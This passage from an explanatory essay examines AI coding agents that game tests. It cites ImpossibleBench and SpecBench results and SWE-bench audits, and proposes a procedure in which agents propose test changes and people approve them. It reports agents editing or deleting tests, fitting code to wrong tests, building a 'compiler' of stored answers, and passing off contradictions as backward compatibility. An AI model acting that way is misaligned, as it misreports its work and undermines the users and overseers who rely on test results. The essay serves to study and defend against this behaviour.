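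When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the cheating rate fell to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. Making the tests read-only instead restored that performance and stopped agents from editing the tests, but agents could still fit their code to them. An agent that never sees a contradictory test can't deliberately fit its code to that test and will rarely pass it by accident, so the near-zero rate doesn't mean that hiding tests made the agents more honest.

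A read-only lock helps more with some models than with others. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory checks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did over 79% of their cheating by editing tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on about 50% of these tasks. A lock that stopped only its test edits would reduce that to about 10% if the model never switched to another method, and wouldn't reduce it at all if the model always switched. Zhong and colleagues found read-only access particularly effective against this model, so it evidently didn't always switch.

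Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, provides newer rates from the short LiveCodeBench problems:

| Model | Impossible tasks it passed | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 180 | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 180 | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 120 | 1.7% |

All of these passes were on tasks with one wrong answer, and none on tasks with contradictory checks. In every case the agent fitted its code to the wrong test without changing the test, so a read-only lock would have prevented none of them. The low rates for Opus and Haiku don't show how those models would behave in a large project, because GPT-5 also cheated far less on the short problems than on SWE-bench.

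The wording of the instructions mattered too. When Zhong and colleagues replaced loose instructions with strict ones that told GPT-5 to stop if a test was flawed, its cheating rate on the short problems with contradictory checks fell from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench tasks, which are larger and more like ordinary work, similarly strict instructions only reduced it from 66% to 54%. A written rule is worth having because it takes little effort to add, but on tasks like these it doesn't replace restricting access to the tests.

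### Single features and combined ones

Every task in ImpossibleBench has a faulty test. SpecBench, by Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI, uses correct tests and examines how well a program's success on the visible tests predicts its success on the hidden ones.

The benchmark's 30 tasks range from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines of code in the researchers' version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agent gets a written description, some starter code and a set of visible tests, and keeps improving its program to pass more of them. Each visible test checks one feature. The hidden tests combine those features without adding new requirements, and a reference program passes both sets.

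In the database task, for example, the visible tests check separately whether the program can select data, join two tables and group the results. A hidden test might combine all three in one query. For the shop, the visible tests might check the refund period and discount codes separately, and a hidden one might return a discounted order and check that the refund matches what the customer paid.

Zhao and colleagues measure the difference between the two pass rates:

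gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

They did about 2,000 runs with Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source agent that they used with several other models. Nearly all the models could pass almost every visible test, but their hidden scores varied widely. Weaker models had larger gaps, and even the strongest had some gap. The table shows four programs that the researchers examined:

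| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| C "compiler" made of stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Genuine C compiler from earlier in the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| SQL database | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| C compiler that Claude built with human guidance | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

Codex first wrote 7,900 lines of a real, if poor, compiler. It then ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved the results, and wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that recognised those programs and returned the saved results. This version was useless for any other program, but the search software around the agent kept whichever version passed more visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler.

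Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, an agent built features separately and didn't make them work together. The SQL database could join tables and group results, but its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join.

The gap also grew with task size. Zhao and colleagues report that it rose by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the reference program's code, or about eight points per doubling. Their detailed analysis gives 27 points, and that figure applies to the 90th percentile (the gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceed), not to a typical run. Code size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

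Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. Combined tests are harder than single-feature ones, so a program with some bugs will do worse on them even if the agent didn't cheat. If each feature works 95% of the time, independently of the others, a test of three features will pass about 86% of the time (0.95³), nine points below a test of one.

The human-guided compiler also shows this. Its developer tested it against a large public suite for C compilers instead of SpecBench's visible tests, and it passed the whole suite. It handled combinations of features in valid programs well, but it accepted many invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The public suite didn't test whether compilers reject such programs, and that omission is enough to explain most of the compiler's gap without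 anyone gaming the tests.

Whatever the cause, a user who looked only at the visible results would have overestimated most of these programs. Adding visible tests of combined features didn't reliably help, since it reduced the SQL database's gap from 35 points to 9 but increased the C compiler's by 25. The SQL task has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth about nine points.

*Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports gaps in smaller programs too. Between 5.6% and 18.8% of programs that passed every visible test, including security tests, failed hidden ones. In one part of the experiment, a model could revise its programs after a failed visible test. All 55 programs passed the visible tests, so the model revised none of them, but five then failed the hidden tests.

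### When the test is at fault

Locking or hiding tests doesn't fix faults in the tests themselves, and even well-known test sets have serious ones. *SWE-bench Verified* grades agents with hidden tests that developers wrote for their own projects. Before OpenAI released it in 2024, three experts reviewed each problem to remove unfair ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one.

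| Result of the review | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests require details of the code that the request doesn't mention | 35.5% |
| Tests check behaviour that the request doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% |
| Total with serious faults | 59.4% |

The engineers looked at problems that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 problems, which means at least 16% of the 500 are faulty.

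One request was for the tool pylint to use type hints, which are notes in Python code about the kind of data it handles. The hidden tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which wasn't mentioned in the request, so a correct program that gave the function any other name would fail. In another case, developers had fixed three bugs at once and the tests checked all three, but the request described only one.

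OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, and later withdrew that recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. After agents reviewed them, a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The faults included tests that were too strict, tests that were too weak, and requests that contradicted their tests.

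These faults do more damage when the tests are hidden. An agent that could read the pylint test would see the name it needed and use it, but if the test is hidden, the agent has to guess the name or remember it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the task didn't state but the model knew from the project's later history. A model may therefore already know some of what a public project's hidden tests require.

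Tests can also be too weak. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a model write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks, then ran them on the developers' fix and on agents' fixes that had passed the original tests. Two of the researchers investigated the cases where the results differed and found 36 tasks with inadequate tests. In one task, the agent had to make a plotting library handle missing data in two lists of numbers. The original test had gaps in both lists at once, and an agent's fix passed it but crashed when only one list had a gap.

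Yu and colleagues found 345 wrong fixes that the benchmark had counted as correct. The extra tests exposed 262 of them. The researchers found the others when they repaired the software that reads the test results, so a mistake can get past even a good test if its result is misreported. The corrections affected 24.4% of the entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and 40.9% on a smaller version, SWE-bench Lite.

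A small number of good tests can expose many failures that a larger suite misses. *BackendForge* (2026) asks agents to build the server side of web applications. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 58.9% of the tasks when graded by the original 7,250 tests. With another 640 tests, mostly about permissions, invalid input and stored data, its success rate fell to 17.9%. Agents can help write such tests. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), an agent's tests for 41 programming-contest problems covered 95% of the faults in the comparison, while the best competing method covered 81%.

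Even a correct test can block refactoring, because refactoring often changes the names and structure that tests depend on. If Striebeck's tests had been read-only, the agent would have had to keep the old functions so that the tests could still call them, which is the compatibility layer he had told it not to build. Making every test permanently read-only would prevent much useful refactoring, and a team that often has to lift the restriction may eventually stop restoring it.

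### Let the agent propose and someone else decide

A team can keep its tests locked and still allow them to change, as long as the agent that wants a change can't approve it. The procedure could work like this:

1. Before the agent starts, a script saves a protected copy of the tests that people have checked. The agent can read and run them, and it keeps its own tests elsewhere.
2. If the agent thinks that a protected test has to change, it submits the old version, the new version and a reason. It then carries on with the rest of the work.
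3. A script approves changes that only update names or locations, provided that the expected answers stay the same and the updated test passes.
4. Any other change goes to someone who knows what the program should do. The request describes the behaviour and not just the code.
5. The final run uses the protected tests, with the approved changes, on a machine that the agent can't alter.

In the earlier refactoring, the agent merged the two date functions and deleted the colleague's test. If the tests were read-only, it would have to submit that deletion for approval. The shop's owner would be asked something like "Should we still give a refund 28 days after delivery?" and would answer yes, showing that the test was inconvenient for the agent but not obsolete. The agent would then have to fix its merged function.

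ImpossibleBench provides some evidence that agents will use such an option. Letting agents stop and flag a faulty task for a person, instead of trying again, reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on tasks with contradictory checks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Performance on the original tasks fell relatively little. The option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1, so the lock is still worth keeping.

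When Zhong and colleagues let agents resubmit after a failure, the average pass rate on ordinary tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but cheating on contradictory tasks rose from 33% to 38%. A Stop hook that sends the agent back to work until every test passes would create the same pressure to cheat. The hook should let the agent stop with one test still failing if it has submitted a proposal about that test.

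Other models aren't very good at making the decision. BOBA-Bench's model reviewers judged finished code correctly only slightly more often than chance. In ImpossibleBench, models that read records of successful cheating on the SWE-bench tasks recognised 42% to 65% of it. One of them accepted code that contradicted the request because the agent had called it backward compatibility.

A model may still be useful for screening proposed tests against a detailed specification. In BackendForge, a reviewing agent rejected 113 tests, most often because they were based on too broad a reading of the task, unsupported claims or gaps in the specification. The agent could catch these problems because the required behaviour was written down in detail, unlike the shop's refund rule.

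The main drawback of protecting tests is the time people spend reviewing proposed changes to them. Suppose a refactoring breaks 40 protected tests, 36 of them only because names have changed, and each proposed change takes a person five minutes to review. Reviewing all 40 would take more than three hours. If the script handles the 36, reviewing the other four takes 20 minutes. Anthropic warns that people are just clicking through by about the tenth approval, so having fewer changes to review also makes the review more reliable.

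The person who runs the shop already knows whether it owes a refund, so if the question is clear, five minutes should be enough to answer it. The engineers in OpenAI's audits had a harder task, because they were judging other people's projects and had to reconstruct what each request meant. Five or more of them examined each task, and they didn't always agree with the agents' findings.

Limiting the procedure to tests that people have checked also reduces the number of requests. Zilberfeld found that an agent had declared tests wrong seven times during a single build, which he learned only by asking Claude to search the logs afterwards. If the agent had just written those tests, asking him about all seven cases would have wasted his time. An unexplained change to a test he had already approved would be worth interrupting him for.

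The procedure doesn't help much if nobody on the project knows the intended behaviour. For example, a test's author may have left years ago, and nobody remembers what the test was for. It's usually safest to keep the test and change the code to pass it, but that may preserve an old mistake.

### What repeated feedback gives away

If an agent never learns the results of hidden tests, it can't fix what it got wrong, but every result it receives reveals something about the tests. Even being told only that their work had failed helped the agents in BOBA-Bench. When BackendForge let DeepSeek V4 Pro run the hidden tests repeatedly and see little more than pass or fail, the model solved 7 of 56 tasks, up from 2.

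Some of this leakage helps a user who wants working software. An agent that counts from purchase, is told its work failed, and then tries counting from delivery has learned something about the shop's rule. But the final pass is weaker evidence, because the agent has had several chances to get past the tests.

Suppose each wrong program has a chance *m* of passing the hidden tests, and the agent submits *k* wrong programs with independent chances of passing. The chance that at least one passes is

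1 − (1 − *m*)*ᵏ*

| Attempts | Chance that a wrong program passes, if *m* = 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 8 | 34% |
| 20 | 64% |

Real attempts usually share some mistakes, so the true chance would grow more slowly. BackendForge's extra successes are also unlikely to be luck, even though it used the same tests for feedback and for the final score. A program has to pass every test for its task, and there are about 140 per task on average. Luck would be a bigger concern for a shop with three hidden refund tests.

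Machine-learning competitions have had this problem for years. Entrants submit a model, see its score on hidden data, adjust the model and resubmit it. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) explains that entrants can end up fitting their models to the hidden data, and that organisers often respond by giving less precise scores and limiting resubmissions. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) points out that the usual statistical guarantees assume that the model is independent of the hidden data, and that repeated feedback breaks this assumption.

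A programming team can use similar limits. *Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (2026) proposes giving students a fixed number of checks against hidden tests, with only coarse results, and then grading them on a separate set. An agent could get three pass-or-fail checks during the work and a final run on tests it has had no feedback from. If the final run fails and the team tells the agent why, the agent has had feedback from those tests too, so someone has to write new ones for the next final run.
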